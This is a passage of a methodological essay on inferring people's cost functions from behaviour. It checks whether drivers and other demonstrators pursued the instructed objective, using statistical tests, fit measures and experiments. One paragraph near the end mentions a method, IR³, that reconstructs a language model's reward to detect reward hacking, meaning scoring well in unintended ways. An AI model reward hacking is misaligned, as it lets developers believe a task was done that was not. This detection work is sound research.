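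Huang and colleagues interpret the larger distances as a sign of avoidance, suggesting that depressed students may have seen the task as not crossing the line rather than getting close to it. This is plausible, particularly since the distance grew over the session without any feedback about performance. But their model did not estimate how unsteady each student's movements were, and they list the failure to account for motor learning and noise as a limitation. They also had no independent measure of where the students meant to stop. Asking them would have been a useful check, though people may not always know what they were aiming for.

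### When participants misunderstand the task

A fitted model can also go wrong when participants want what the researcher thinks they want but misunderstand how to get it. The two-stage task is a well-studied example. A participant chooses between two symbols, each of which leads to one of two second-stage states in 70% of trials and to the other in 30%. The participant then makes a second choice, which brings a reward with a probability that changes slowly over the session.

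Psychologists use the task to separate two ways of learning. A model-free learner repeats choices that were followed by a reward, while a model-based learner uses what it knows about how the symbols lead to the states. Suppose a participant chooses the first symbol, reaches the state it rarely leads to, and wins a reward there. A model-free learner will tend to choose the first symbol again. A model-based learner will tend to switch to the second symbol, which leads to that state more often. Most studies find that people mix the two.

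The research blog post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes an experiment on habits in which participants responded to rewards in a way that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. The researchers concluded that the participants must have misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave reasons for the rare transitions. The new instructions, meant to reduce confusion, also removed the evidence of model-free learning.

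*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, a conference poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), reports early estimates of a weight for each participant that runs from 0 for purely model-free choices to 1 for purely model-based ones. The median weight was 0.39 in the original study of the task and 0.27 in a later one with 206 people. It was 0.76 and 0.79 in two versions with a story, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, which kept the original task's transition and reward probabilities. However, the story versions had only 45 participants in total, and the separate experiments may have differed in other ways.

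Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated purely model-based learners with a false idea of the task. One type believed that a particular first-stage symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next. The standard analysis classified these learners as a mixture of model-based and model-free. The published article, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020), reports evidence that many real participants have important misconceptions about the task, and argues that people use a wider variety of learning models than the two usual categories allow. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) describes the opposite mistake, in which purely model-free learners looked model-based after small changes to the task.

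In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) used a single experiment to test the effect of an explanation. Volunteers completed three sessions of 300 trials in a simpler version of the task without being told how it worked. The researchers then explained the structure to some of them before a fourth session. Among volunteers who had shown no significant model-based learning by the third session, 21 of the 41 who heard the explanation showed it in the fourth, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not.

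This is good evidence that what people are told changes the strategy a researcher infers, but weaker evidence that model-free behaviour comes only from misunderstanding the task. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues fitted three model-based learners with false beliefs to the sessions before the explanation, and all three did worse than the usual models. About half of the volunteers also showed no significant model-based learning after hearing how the task worked. When other researchers repeated the magic-carpet experiment with 59 people, they again found a mixture of the two strategies, and excluding everyone who had failed a comprehension question made no meaningful difference.

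The instructions given to participants can affect the cost function fitted to their behavior. If the Purdue students had driven again after being told more clearly whether speed or lane position took priority, a change in their fitted weights would have suggested that the first set reflected their understanding of the task as well as their preferences.

### What a benchmark reveals and a small task leaves out

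The forced-choice results, a separate measurement of perceptual uncertainty, showed that the Kalman filter's estimates were several times too large. Without those results, the estimates would have looked good, because they had a correlation above 0.88 with the benchmark for every participant, and Bonnen and colleagues had found that they were stable after less than two minutes of tracking.

Benchmarks are easier to find for perception and movement than for goals. Some researchers therefore infer only the costs and measure or assume everything else. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) do this in their examples in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, because researchers often have accurate models of how a hand moves and how its errors grow with force, but know much less about what a participant is trying to minimise. Huang and colleagues take the same approach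 with their separate reaction task. Their approach depends on participants treating the two tasks alike, and they acknowledge that motivation may have affected how fast the students pushed the joystick.

Researchers who estimate beliefs and costs together may be unable to tell the two apart from behaviour alone. Straub, Niehues and colleagues show that this problem arises even in simple models of perception and action, and use their method to examine when data are sufficient to separate beliefs from costs. In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (2023), Straub, Koeppl and colleagues separate uncertainty from costs in a simulated task where a movement can both gather information and approach a goal. Their method also handles movements that do not follow the linear equations of the tracking models, which brings it closer to tasks such as driving.

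But the experiments remain much simpler than driving. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, point out that laboratory participants usually pursue a goal set by instructions or payment. People walking over rough ground choose their own balance between the risk of tripping, energy use and available time, and they plan at least five steps ahead. Rothkopf and Hayhoe recommend combining experiments that keep this structure, while controlling what the person can see and do, with inverse models that estimate the person's private costs.

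A person tracking a spot with a cursor has little reason to want the cursor anywhere else. Participants in these experiments mostly depart from the instructed objective by adding to it, such as by also trying to save effort or stay clear of the line. Drivers, however, have years of habit and a speed at which they feel comfortable, and may replace the instructed speed altogether. Of the models here, only Huang and colleagues' could represent such a replacement, and they tested it on a course about 10 cm long, with no danger in going too fast and no penalty for arriving late.

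## How closely drivers keep to instructed speeds and speed limits

Drivers on real roads depart from an instructed speed even when they are trying to follow it. *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* (Khoshkdahan, Laskov and Vinel, 2026) examines how people decide whether to stop at a traffic light that turns yellow. Thirty drivers in Germany took turns in the same Audi A6 on a straight, empty road with a single light. The experimenters told them to approach at 40, 50 or 60 km/h, and some also made runs at 70 km/h. The experimenters allowed deviations of about 5 km/h either way so that holding the speed would not distract the drivers from the light.

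The light changed when the car was 12 to 79 metres away, and satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres gave the car's true speed at that moment. Drivers were below the instructed speed in 78.8% of the 449 runs and averaged 2.26 km/h below it, with a standard deviation of 2.83 km/h. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 83% of the runs were within the 5 km/h that the instruction permitted.

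### Obeying a speedometer that reads high

Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out that manufacturers deliberately make speedometers read high, and that the shortfall is consistent with this. A driver who holds the needle at 60 km/h is travelling at perhaps 57 or 58 km/h, and will appear disobedient in a model fitted to the satellite data.

The average shortfall is only 0.63 m/s, but by the shrinkage formula it would leave about 39% of the fitted speed correction for a driver whose speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. Recruiting more drivers would not help, because they would all read the same dial. It would be better to use the displayed speed in the cost function. If the dial reads 4% high, the speed term becomes C·(1.04v − v_tgt)², which is at its minimum when the driver keeps the displayed speed at the target.

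The speedometer is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not establish it because the researchers recorded the car's true speed and not what the dial showed. The shortfall mostly grew with the instructed speed, as it would if the dial read high by a fixed percentage. An average shortfall of about 4% would mean 1.7 km/h at 40 km/h and 3.0 km/h at 70 km/h. Khoshkdahan and colleagues note that higher speeds are also harder to hold. The drivers may also have slowed down because they were approaching a light that nearly always changed. The researchers included one run in which the light stayed green to reduce this anticipation, but that may not have been enough.

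### Truck drivers with their own set speeds

In *Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles*, Romano, Godio and colleagues (2026) model drivers as aiming for a desired speed, which need not be the posted speed. The tactical part of the model sets this desired speed from the speed limit, the bends ahead and similar cues, and the operational part controls the pedals to bring the truck to it.

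Romano and colleagues had eight professional truck drivers drive a simulated 40-tonne truck along an empty country road for about ten minutes. They told the drivers to respect the speed limits and otherwise drive as normally as possible. On six stretches with a limit of 70 km/h, the road sloped up or down by 1.5% to 5.5%, which disturbed the truck's speed. For each driver and slope, the researchers looked for the desired speed and the three controller settings that best reproduced the recorded speed and pedal positions. They fitted the desired speed because the results were very sensitive to it, and a wrong value would have biased the controller settings. Jensen and colleagues instead kept the desired speed in the formula at 20 m/s for every student in their simulator.

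The model assumed that each driver's desired speed stayed constant along a slope, and Romano and colleagues conclude that this was only partly true. They plot the speeds of two drivers, who both kept a steady speed most of the time, although one strayed noticeably more than the other. Romano and colleagues do not quantify these deviations. The fitted controller settings varied widely between drivers and between slopes, and they suspect that changes in desired speed explain some of the most extreme values.

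The truck was part of the problem on uphill stretches. Lifting 40 tonnes up a 5.5% slope at 70 km/h takes about 420 kW, not counting air and rolling resistance. Many truck engines can't deliver that much power, so a driver who slows down on such a climb may still want to drive at 70 km/h throughout. In the fits for the uphill stretches, the controller settings often reached the edge of the permitted range.

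The drivers may also have corrected their speed only now and then. Romano and colleagues tried a second controller that holds the pedal still until the speed error passes a threshold. They do not report whether it fitted better than the first, and people judge speed poorly in simulators, so drivers on real roads may correct more often. But a driver who behaves like this second controller makes no corrections near the desired speed and firm corrections when far from it. If most of a recording falls within the threshold, a squared speed term will get a small weight even if its target speed is right.

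Romano and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator averaged about 60 km/h in bends with a radius of 250 metres, although the limit was 70 km/h. The fitted curve implies about 51 km/h at 125 metres. Speeds varied between drivers by 16% (one standard deviation), or nearly 10 km/h at 60 km/h. After accounting for the driver and the bend, the remaining variation was only about 5%. Each driver was therefore fairly consistent in the simulator, and a separate target for each would have worked much better than one for all.

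On real roads the pattern was the reverse. In logs from 25 trucks covering about 49,000 bends, differences between trucks came to 5.6%, while the unexplained variation was about 18%. Traffic, visibility and road conditions could all contribute. Even a target fitted to each driver would miss most of that variation unless it also changed with the situation.

When the speed limit in the simulator went from 70 to 60 km/h or back, some drivers barely changed speed, because they were already travelling as fast as they wanted to.

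### Speed terms for traffic without instructions

Researchers learn many driving cost functions from recordings of ordinary traffic, in which nobody tells the drivers how fast to go. The researchers still have to decide what the speed term should reward, and their choices differ considerably between published models.

In *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018) use the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit as a feature, which they describe as the driver's incentive to reach the limit. They add a separate feature for dense traffic, which compares the gap to the car in front with the gap that a standard car-following formula recommends. When a driver stays below the limit behind a slow car, the gap can therefore also explain the lower speed.

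Wu and colleagues use the speed limit in the same way for cars in a roundabout, but without the car-following feature. For cars crossing without interacting, they report a weight of 0.14 on speed, compared with 1 on forward acceleration and braking, and conclude that drivers care more about acceleration. But a roundabout forces most drivers to slow down whatever speed they would like, so a low weight on reaching the limit is hard to interpret. The weight on sideways acceleration was only 0.001, which would mean that drivers hardly notice being pushed sideways in a tight bend. The fit included a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero, which may partly explain the result. It would be risky to treat these weights as a description of what the drivers wanted.

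In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig replace the speed limit with the average speed of the four closest cars as the target speed. Their recordings are seven-second clips of motorway lane changes in the United States and Germany. Unlike a speed limit, this target adjusts to congestion. However, many drivers change lanes because the car in front is too slow for them, and the average includes that car. The average also covers the whole clip, so it includes speeds the driver could not have seen when the manoeuvre began.

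*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses speed itself as a feature, with no target speed, to represent the wish to arrive as soon as possible.

To compare these choices, suppose a driver on a motorway with a 70 mph limit prefers to drive at 75 mph. In the recording, the driver briefly reaches 77 mph, and the four closest cars average 66 mph. The table also includes the Delft study of German lane changes, which used each vehicle's highest recorded speed.

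| Speed term | Used by | Assumed wish of the driver | Best speed according to the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference from the limit | Sun and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | To travel at the limit | 70 mph |
| Squared difference from nearby cars | Samavi and colleagues | To keep pace with traffic | 66 mph |
| Squared difference from the highest recorded speed | The Delft study | To return to the fastest speed in the clip | 77 mph |
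| Speed itself | *Driving Behavior Modeling* | To go faster | No upper limit |

None of the terms has its best value at 75 mph. The last one avoids a wrong constant, but it cannot represent any preferred speed. The modelled driver in that paper chooses among five-second plans that end up to 5 m/s faster or slower than they began. For a car travelling steadily on an empty road, both the reward for extra speed and the discomfort of accelerating grow in proportion to the change in speed, so the best plan is either to keep the current speed or to add the full 5 m/s. The same choice is best again five seconds later, whatever the car's speed. The problem may rarely have affected the fit, because the recordings come from an American motorway between 7:50 and 8:05 a.m., when a car in front would have held most drivers back.

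### How many drivers exceed the limit

According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024, and 44% did so on motorways. On single carriageways with the national speed limit, which is 60 mph for cars, 9% exceeded it.

The figures come from automatic counters in free-flowing traffic, away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras. The Department for Transport warns that the figures do not measure compliance across the whole road network. These locations are an advantage for judging a target speed, because drivers there can largely choose their own speed.

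Of the three limits, the one for single carriageways is probably the worst estimate of the speed drivers aim for. If all drivers aimed for it and missed by similar amounts in either direction, about half would exceed it. Only 9% do, so most are probably aiming for a lower speed.

Many of the British motorway drivers seem to have meant to exceed the 70 mph limit, rather than aiming for 70 and missing slightly. Speedometers read high, so drivers who kept the needle at 70 would mostly be travelling below 70. The German drivers, who were trying to hold an instructed speed, were at or above it in only about a fifth of their runs, though the comparison is loose because they were approaching a traffic light. The percentages do not show by how much the British drivers exceeded the limit, which matters more for a fitted weight than how many did.

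### The reasons drivers give

Counters record speeds but not motives, so researchers also survey drivers. Carscoops' *Speeding Is The New Normal* (2026) reports on a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, in which 79% of respondents said they speed at least occasionally. The share who exceed the posted limit may be higher, because on most types of road, respondents did not call it speeding until a driver was about 10 mph over. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Most Coloradans speed on highways, new CDOT report says* (2026) reports that 73% of the state's residents said they speed on main highways at least some of the time.

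In the AAA survey, 31% said they speed to get past slower drivers, 25% to arrive sooner and 21% to avoid holding up traffic. The model that rewards speed itself roughly fits drivers who want to arrive sooner, and the model based on nearby cars roughly fits those who worry about holding others up. Neither model fits the most common reason, getting past slower drivers, very well, because a driver may speed up to pass someone and then slow down again. A single driver could have all three reasons on one trip.

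Drivers' reasons for not speeding cast doubt on the squared term itself. The most common were avoiding tickets (79%) and reducing the chance of a crash (72%). A driver who worries about tickets has a reason to stay below the limit but not to reach it. That driver's reward should fall only above the limit, or perhaps only above the speed at which the police start to pull people over, but the squared difference from 70 mph penalises 60 mph as heavily as 80 mph.

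People may not report their reasons accurately, and a survey cannot show which reason applied to a particular recorded drive. The counters and surveys also do not measure how much a better speed term would change the fitted weights. Wu and colleagues and Samavi and colleagues could have tested this with their traffic recordings, but each group kept the same speed target throughout. Wu and colleagues compared fitting algorithms, and Samavi and colleagues compared models with and without a feature for erratic neighbouring cars.

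## How to detect that demonstrators followed another objective

A researcher can look for a wrong target speed in an existing recording, and most of the checks take less work than the original fit. The six checks below start with the raw data and end with a comparison between conditions. The example is again the driver with C = 0.5 and D = 1, who was told to hold 20 m/s but cruises at 23 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s.

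### Checking the recording before fitting

The researcher should first compare the driven speeds with the instructed 20 m/s, separately for straights, bends and the stretches after obstacles. An overall average can mislead because speeds above and below 20 m/s cancel out, as they may have done for the Purdue students. The example driver is easier to detect, because their speed is below 20 m/s only about 0.1% of the time, while someone who aimed for 20 m/s and missed equally often above and below would be under it half the time.

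Plotting acceleration against speed also helps. The example driver accelerates at 0.35 m/s² on average when travelling at 22 m/s and brakes at the same average rate at 24 m/s. The average acceleration crosses zero at 23 m/s, so the plot shows the preferred speed without a cost function.

A recording with 60 samples a second needs thinning before the fit, because a fit to the individual samples can miss even firm corrections. One way is to take the speed every second or two, about as often as the driver makes a new choice, and pair each reading with the average acceleration until the next.

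### Refitting without the bounds

When a fit with a lower bound of zero on the weight C returns exactly zero, the best value without the bound may be negative. A negative C means that the driver tended to move away from the target during the recording. Removing the bound is safe in the model of Jensen and colleagues because their drivers choose from a finite list of about 400 actions. The probabilities sum to one whatever the sign of C, and the log-likelihood stays concave.

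The zero becomes −0.13 for the driver who was speeding up from 20 towards 24 m/s, and −0.44 for the driver who kept the pedal still in 90 of 100 choices at 23 m/s. Both drivers prefer a speed other than 20 m/s, but neither dislikes it.

The cruising driver passes this check because the fit with 20 in the formula gives a small positive C of 0.036. A positive weight is therefore not evidence that the target is right.

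### Estimating the target speed

The third check is to fit the target along with the weights. Multiplying out the speed term gives

C·(v − v_tgt)² = C·v² − 2C·v_tgt·v + a constant

The constant has no effect on the driver's choices, so the researcher can replace the speed term with two features, v² with weight w2 and v with weight w1, and calculate the preferred speed as −w1/(2·w2). For the example driver, w2 is 0.5 and w1 is −23, which gives 23 m/s. The cost is still a weighted sum of known features, so Jensen and colleagues' proof of concavity applies. The proof would not apply to a direct search over v_tgt, because C and v_tgt multiply each other.

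The fit must allow w1 to be negative. If every weight had to be at least zero, as in the Purdue fits, no positive preferred speed would be possible. The formula also works only if w2 is clearly positive. If w2 is negative, the formula gives the speed the driver avoids most, and if it is close to zero, the result could be almost any number.

The comparison is simpler if the researcher measures speed relative to the instructed value. With v − 20 and its square as the features, the instructed target corresponds to w1 = 0, and the example driver has w1 = −3. The researcher can also let the preferred speed depend on the road by adding a third feature, with weight w3, that equals v in bends and zero elsewhere. The preferred speed in bends is then −(w1 + w3)/(2·w2), where w1 is again the weight on v itself.

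### How many decisions the comparison needs

The fourth check is whether the free target improves the fit by more than chance would. For the cruising driver, it raises the log-likelihood by about 0.16 nats per independent decision. The likelihood-ratio test doubles the total gain and compares it with 3.84, the usual 5% threshold for one extra parameter. Twelve decisions reach the threshold on average, and about two dozen give an 80% chance of reaching it. The number depends on the gap between the preferred and instructed speeds:

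| Gap (m/s) | Gain per decision (nats) | Decisions needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 48 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 11 |

The gain levels off because a fit with a badly wrong target can still describe the accelerations fairly well with C close to zero. The strength of the preference matters more. A driver with C = 0.05 and the same 3 m/s gap would have to make about 640 decisions, or about twenty minutes of driving at one decision every two seconds.

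A dozen decisions are enough to reject 20 m/s as the driver's preferred speed, but not to estimate that speed precisely. The standard error of the estimate is about 1.5 m/s divided by the square root of the number of decisions. With a hundred decisions, the estimate is accurate to about 0.3 m/s either way.

Samples taken 60 times a second are not independent decisions. Suppose a driver who prefers 20 m/s makes one choice a second, and the recording repeats each choice 60 times. Treating the samples as independent multiplies the test statistic by 60, so a test that should wrongly reject 20 m/s in 5% of cases does so in about 80%. Straub and Rothkopf had a similar concern about the 60 frames a second in their comparison of tracking models.

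Treating each whole drive as one independent unit avoids the problem. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) derives confidence intervals that assume independence between trajectories but not between the actions within a trajectory. The 19 trajectories in the Purdue experiment come from only six people, so even these are not fully independent.

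### Predicting other drives

The likelihood-ratio test also assumes that the larger model is correct. If the driver accepts any speed between 18 and 22, both models are wrong and the 3.84 threshold is unreliable. The researcher can instead fit both models to some of the drives and compare the log-probabilities they assign to the decisions in the remaining drives.

In *Validation of Stochastic Optimal Control Models for Goal-Directed Human Movements* (2022), Karg, Stoll and colleagues asked 14 people to use a steering wheel to follow a line that jumped from side to side on a screen. They fitted three models to each person's turns in one direction and tested them on the turns in the other. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting a constant. The most detailed model scored 0.989 for the average steering angle in the test. For the variance of the angle between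 repetitions, its average score fell from 0.90 on the data used for fitting to −7.6 in the test.

One participant, who scored about −107, accounts for almost all of that negative average. The other 13 average roughly zero, which still means the predictions were useless. Karg and colleagues think that 14 repetitions of a movement were too few to measure its variance. Without the test, the fit to the variance would have looked good.

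To test a model's target speed, the held-out drives should include some stretches where the driver speeds back up from a low speed, because while the example driver is cruising, the model with the wrong target predicts the next few seconds almost as well as the right one.

### Simulating the quantity in doubt

The fifth check is to simulate long drives from the fitted weights and compare their speeds with the driver's. Suppose the example driver makes a choice every 1.7 seconds, which produces the standard deviation of 1 m/s in the driver's speed. The driver averages 23 m/s, but the model fitted with 20 in the formula averages 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 3.2 m/s.

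The average squared distance from 20 is still 10 in both cases. For the driver, 9 comes from the gap and 1 from the variation, while for the model all 10 comes from variation. A researcher who checked only this feature, the one in the cost function, would find perfect agreement. So the simulation is informative only about quantities that the fit did not already match. Jensen and colleagues found their problem with speed by comparing simulated and real speeds, although the simulated positions were good.

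### Comparing conditions

A fitted cost function is supposed to describe the person, so it should stay roughly the same when only the conditions change. Economists rely on this when they predict the effects of new policies. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market that Rust and other economists estimated under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They used it to predict the effects of lower taxes, but the tax had hardly varied in the past, so there was little data to test the model against. A researcher who studies driving can usually test for this by recording drivers under a second condition.

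If the target speed is fixed at 20, the estimate of C for the driver who prefers 23 is 0.036 when cruising and 0.63 when joining the road slowly. If the target speed is estimated as well, both recordings give C = 0.5, D = 1 and a preferred speed of 23. The large difference between the first two estimates of C is a warning that something is wrong with the model, but it doesn't identify the problem.

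A change in all the weights at once does not necessarily mean that the objective has changed. Villin and colleagues treat a difference in consistency as a rescaling of the reward, so a driver who becomes more consistent with practice will have larger weights but the same preferred speed and ratio of C to D. A test for a different objective should therefore compare the preferred speed and this ratio.

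Varied conditions also make a wrong model easier to detect. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may explain a single demonstration reasonably well even if the person wants something the robot cannot represent. With enough different demonstrations, no single hypothesis will explain them all.

### What each kind of departure looks like

The six checks can show that a driver did not pursue the instructed speed, but may not show why. The table gives the pattern to expect in a single recording of a driver told to hold 20 m/s.

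| Reason for the departure | Recorded speeds | Fit with a free target |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to speed | Drift, with no speed the driver returns to | w2 near zero, so no reliable preferred speed |
| Another preferred speed | Corrections towards that speed | w2 clearly positive, target at that speed |
| Accepted range, such as 18 to 22 | Few corrections inside the range, firm ones outside | Target inside the range, w2 too small |
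| Misread dial | Corrections towards the wrong true speed | Same as for another preferred speed |
| Misunderstanding, such as taking 20 as a minimum | Rarely below 20, free choice above it | Target above 20, poor fit near 20 |
| Inability to go faster | Many readings at one limit, with the pedal fully down | Target near the limit, unless the model knows about the limit |

The case where demonstrators accept a range of speeds is the easiest to miss, because the estimated target speed is correct and only its weight is wrong. The range shows up as a flat stretch with steep ends in a plot of acceleration against speed. Demonstrators who misread the speed dial produce the same data as demonstrators who prefer a different speed, so the researcher needs a new experiment to tell them apart.

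### Experiments that separate the explanations

The most informative experiment is to give the same driver several instructed speeds on the same road and plot driven speed against instructed speed. The slope is 1 if the driver complies and 0 if the driver ignores the instruction. Many drivers will probably fall in between. If the driver chooses a speed v to minimize a·(v − instructed speed)² + b·(v − preferred speed)², then v is a weighted average of the instructed and preferred speeds, and the slope is a/(a + b).

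Someone who drives at 23 m/s when told to hold 20 m/s may want to drive at 23, or may prefer 26 and give equal weight to that preference and the instruction. The free-target fit gives 23 in both cases. If the instruction changes to 16, the first driver stays at 23 and the second slows to 21. With one drive each at instructed speeds of 16, 20 and 24 m/s, and a standard deviation of 1 m/s between drives under the same instruction, the slope of driven speed against instructed speed has a standard error of about 0.18. Three drives at each instructed speed reduce it to 0.10.

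*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same principle to teach robots. The person moves an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only the moved object can explain the change in preference.

A second experiment corrects the display to show the true speed. A driver who was obeying a faulty dial then moves to 20. In a third experiment, the experimenter pays drivers for staying close to the instructed speed. If the payment adds p·(v − 20)² to the example driver's cost, the driver slows from 23 to 21.5 when p is 0.5, which equals the driver's own C. A driver who is indifferent to speed needs only a small payment to aim for 20.

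| Reason for the departure | Slope of driven on instructed speed | Corrected display | Payment for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference to speed | Near 0, with a lot of scatter | No change | A small payment is enough |
| Another preferred speed | 0, or between 0 and 1 for a compromise | No move to 20 | Gradual move as the payment rises |
| Accepted range | About 1 over large changes | No change | Range narrows |
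| Misread dial | Near 1, with an offset | Driver moves to 20 | No change |
| Taking 20 as a minimum | 0 below the driver's own speed, 1 above it | No change | Change only if the payment rule reveals the mistake |
| Inability to go faster | 1 up to the limit, 0 beyond it | No change | No change |

The German drivers who approached a traffic light at three or four instructed speeds come closest to the pattern expected from a misread speedometer, since the amount by which they drove too slowly mostly grew with the instructed speed. Nobody corrected their speedometer, so that explanation remains untested. Paying drivers has its own disadvantage because it changes their objective, so paid drives cannot show what they prefer when unpaid. Payment may also make them check the speedometer more often.

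A comprehension check is the easiest of these experiments to run. Before the drive, the experimenter can ask the driver which instruction takes priority when speed and lane position conflict, and afterwards ask what speed the driver was aiming for. A correct answer shows that the driver understood the task, but not that the driver paid attention to every part of it.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people show a robot arm how to carry a mug across a table. They told everyone about all four objectives, including staying away from a laptop and from people, and reminded them before each condition. On average, new demonstrations improved the learned reward only when the robot had named the feature it was uncertain about. On a scale where the possible rewards span 1, the average change was +0.021 when the robot named the feature, −0.018 without guidance,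 and −0.016 when people were instead shown the robot's current behaviour. The effect is small, and the robot always named the right feature, so the experiment tested the value of naming it, not the method for choosing which feature to name.

Merker and colleagues detect possibly neglected features from variation between demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady if they attend to it, so a feature that varies widely may have been neglected. Merker and colleagues then ask about that feature, because indifference and inattention look the same in demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) extends this approach by using the same detection method to choose which pairs of behaviours a person should compare.

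In the driving example, the method's result depends on how the researcher defines the feature. The driver's speed has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, which correctly suggests that the driver attends to speed. But the squared difference between the speed and 20 m/s has a standard deviation of about 6.2, compared with 1.4 for an equally steady driver who prefers 20 m/s. A researcher who used the squared difference could conclude that the driver at 23 m/s was neglecting speed.

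### Formal tests and measures of fit

Economists can test whether any version of a model could have produced the data. *Estimating Welfare Effects in a Nonparametric Choice Model* (2020), a study of school vouchers, tests whether any demand function that meets its restrictions could generate the observed enrolment shares. A similar test for driving needs no fitting. If the target is 20 m/s, C ≥ 0 and the reward includes only the speed and acceleration terms, a driver above 20 m/s can never be more likely to accelerate than to brake. At 22 m/s, the example driver accelerates in about 74% of choices, which no permitted weights can reproduce.

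Other tests are for data in which each observation depends on earlier ones. *Fitting Dynamically Misspecified Models* (2024) measures a distance between the model and the data that is zero only if the model reproduces the variances and correlations over time. The test can cover all the variables or just one, so a researcher could test speed alone to keep good predictions of position from hiding a poor fit in speed.

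Passing a goodness-of-fit test is weak evidence for a model when another model makes similar predictions. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* (2017) simulated samples of 200 observations from a logit model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options, and tested whether a probit model could explain them. In one set of simulations, the nine tests rejected the probit model in 3.2% to 7.7% of cases, about as often as they should reject a correct model. Logit and probit curves have almost the same shape, so these low rates are only weak evidence against the tests. But a test could miss a wrong target speed for the same reason if the recording contains only speeds at which the models with the wrong and correct targets predict similar accelerations.

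Measures of fit indicate how large a fault is. *Inverse Optimization* (2015) proposes one for linear problems, the coefficient of complementarity:

ρ = 1 − (error of the best cost function) / (average error of a set of candidate cost functions)

Like R² in regression, ρ lies between 0 and 1 and never falls when the researcher lets another component of the cost vary. The paper therefore warns against overfitting and says that no universal threshold separates good fits from bad ones. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* (2018) extends the measure to many observed decisions.

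The driving example shows why a threshold on explained variation would not work. Most of the variation in the driver's accelerations is noise, so even the correct model explains only about 30% of it. That is still far more than the roughly 3% explained by the model with a target of 20. Comparing the two models is fair only if they use the same baseline, unlike the two R² values in UCLA's test-score example.

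A researcher can also compare the fitted cost with a more flexible estimate. Van der Laan and colleagues use the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities as a substitute reward. It gives the correct difference in value between two ways of behaving, though not the true reward. If a cost function with five weights gives a clearly different answer, its form is probably wrong. This comparison relies on the Boltzmann model and a known discount factor, so it cannot test either.

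### Measuring what the recording leaves out

Sometimes demonstrators act on information that is missing from the recorded data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose one treatment for patients with low blood pressure and another for the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure and a quarter of patients have low readings, an ordinary fit will make the second treatment look better and a quarter of the decisions look like mistakes.

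One method first fits a single reward to all the trajectories, then holds that reward fixed and searches for the smallest adjustments to individual trajectories that would make the actions look close to optimal. In a simulated navigation task, the instruction to go left or right at a fork was hidden from the learner. The fitted reward alone predicted 68% of actions at the fork correctly, and the adjustments raised this to 99.6%. The total adjustment was 1.2 with one fork, 1.1 when the same hidden instruction controlled two forks, and 2.7 when each of the two forks had its own.

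Benac and colleagues also used intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. The average adjustment was 13.7 when the learner received only the time, 13.6 when it also received some uninformative measurements, and 5.6 when it received all the recorded measurements. The measure therefore seems to respond to relevant information and not to the number of variables. But it has no absolute scale, and it assumes that the experts acted almost optimally.

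That assumption makes sense for clinicians, but it is in doubt for drivers who were given an instruction. If every student wanted 23 m/s, the flexible shared reward would learn that preference in the first step, and the adjustments would be close to zero. To test whether drivers followed the instruction, a researcher would have to build the instructed speed into the shared reward. Large adjustments around bends would then suggest that the formula fails there, but the cause could be either a motive or information that the formula omits.

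### Objectives that no fit can separate

Before relying on any of these methods, a researcher should test them on simulated demonstrators whose objectives are known. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward behind a trained language model's behaviour to find reward hacking, which means scoring well in unintended ways. It first tested this reconstruction on models trained with five known reward functions.

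Such a trial shows whether the method can find the faults that the researcher thought of. It cannot show that a well-fitting objective is the demonstrator's own. The driving model provides an exact example. Suppose a driver prefers 20 m/s but also likes pressing the accelerator, with the cost

0.5·(v + 1.2u − 20)² + u² − 3.6u

Here v is the present speed and u is the acceleration. The average acceleration is −0.35·(v − 23), the same as for the driver who prefers 23, and all the probabilities are the same too. Within this model, adding v as a feature is equivalent to adding a constant preference for acceleration. A free-target fit will therefore give a preferred speed of 23 for both drivers, and neither more data nor a better test will distinguish them.

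A more flexible reward class makes detection harder, since an unrestricted class can fit almost any behaviour. Adding features until the fit is good can therefore hide a wrong target instead of correcting it.

New instructions can still distinguish the two drivers. If the experimenter asks for 16 m/s, the driver who prefers 23 stays at 23, while the one who likes accelerating settles at 19, again 3 m/s too fast. A speedometer that reads 3 m/s too low would produce the same 19, so the experimenter would also have to check it.

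## Methods that treat the instruction as evidence about the demonstrator's objective

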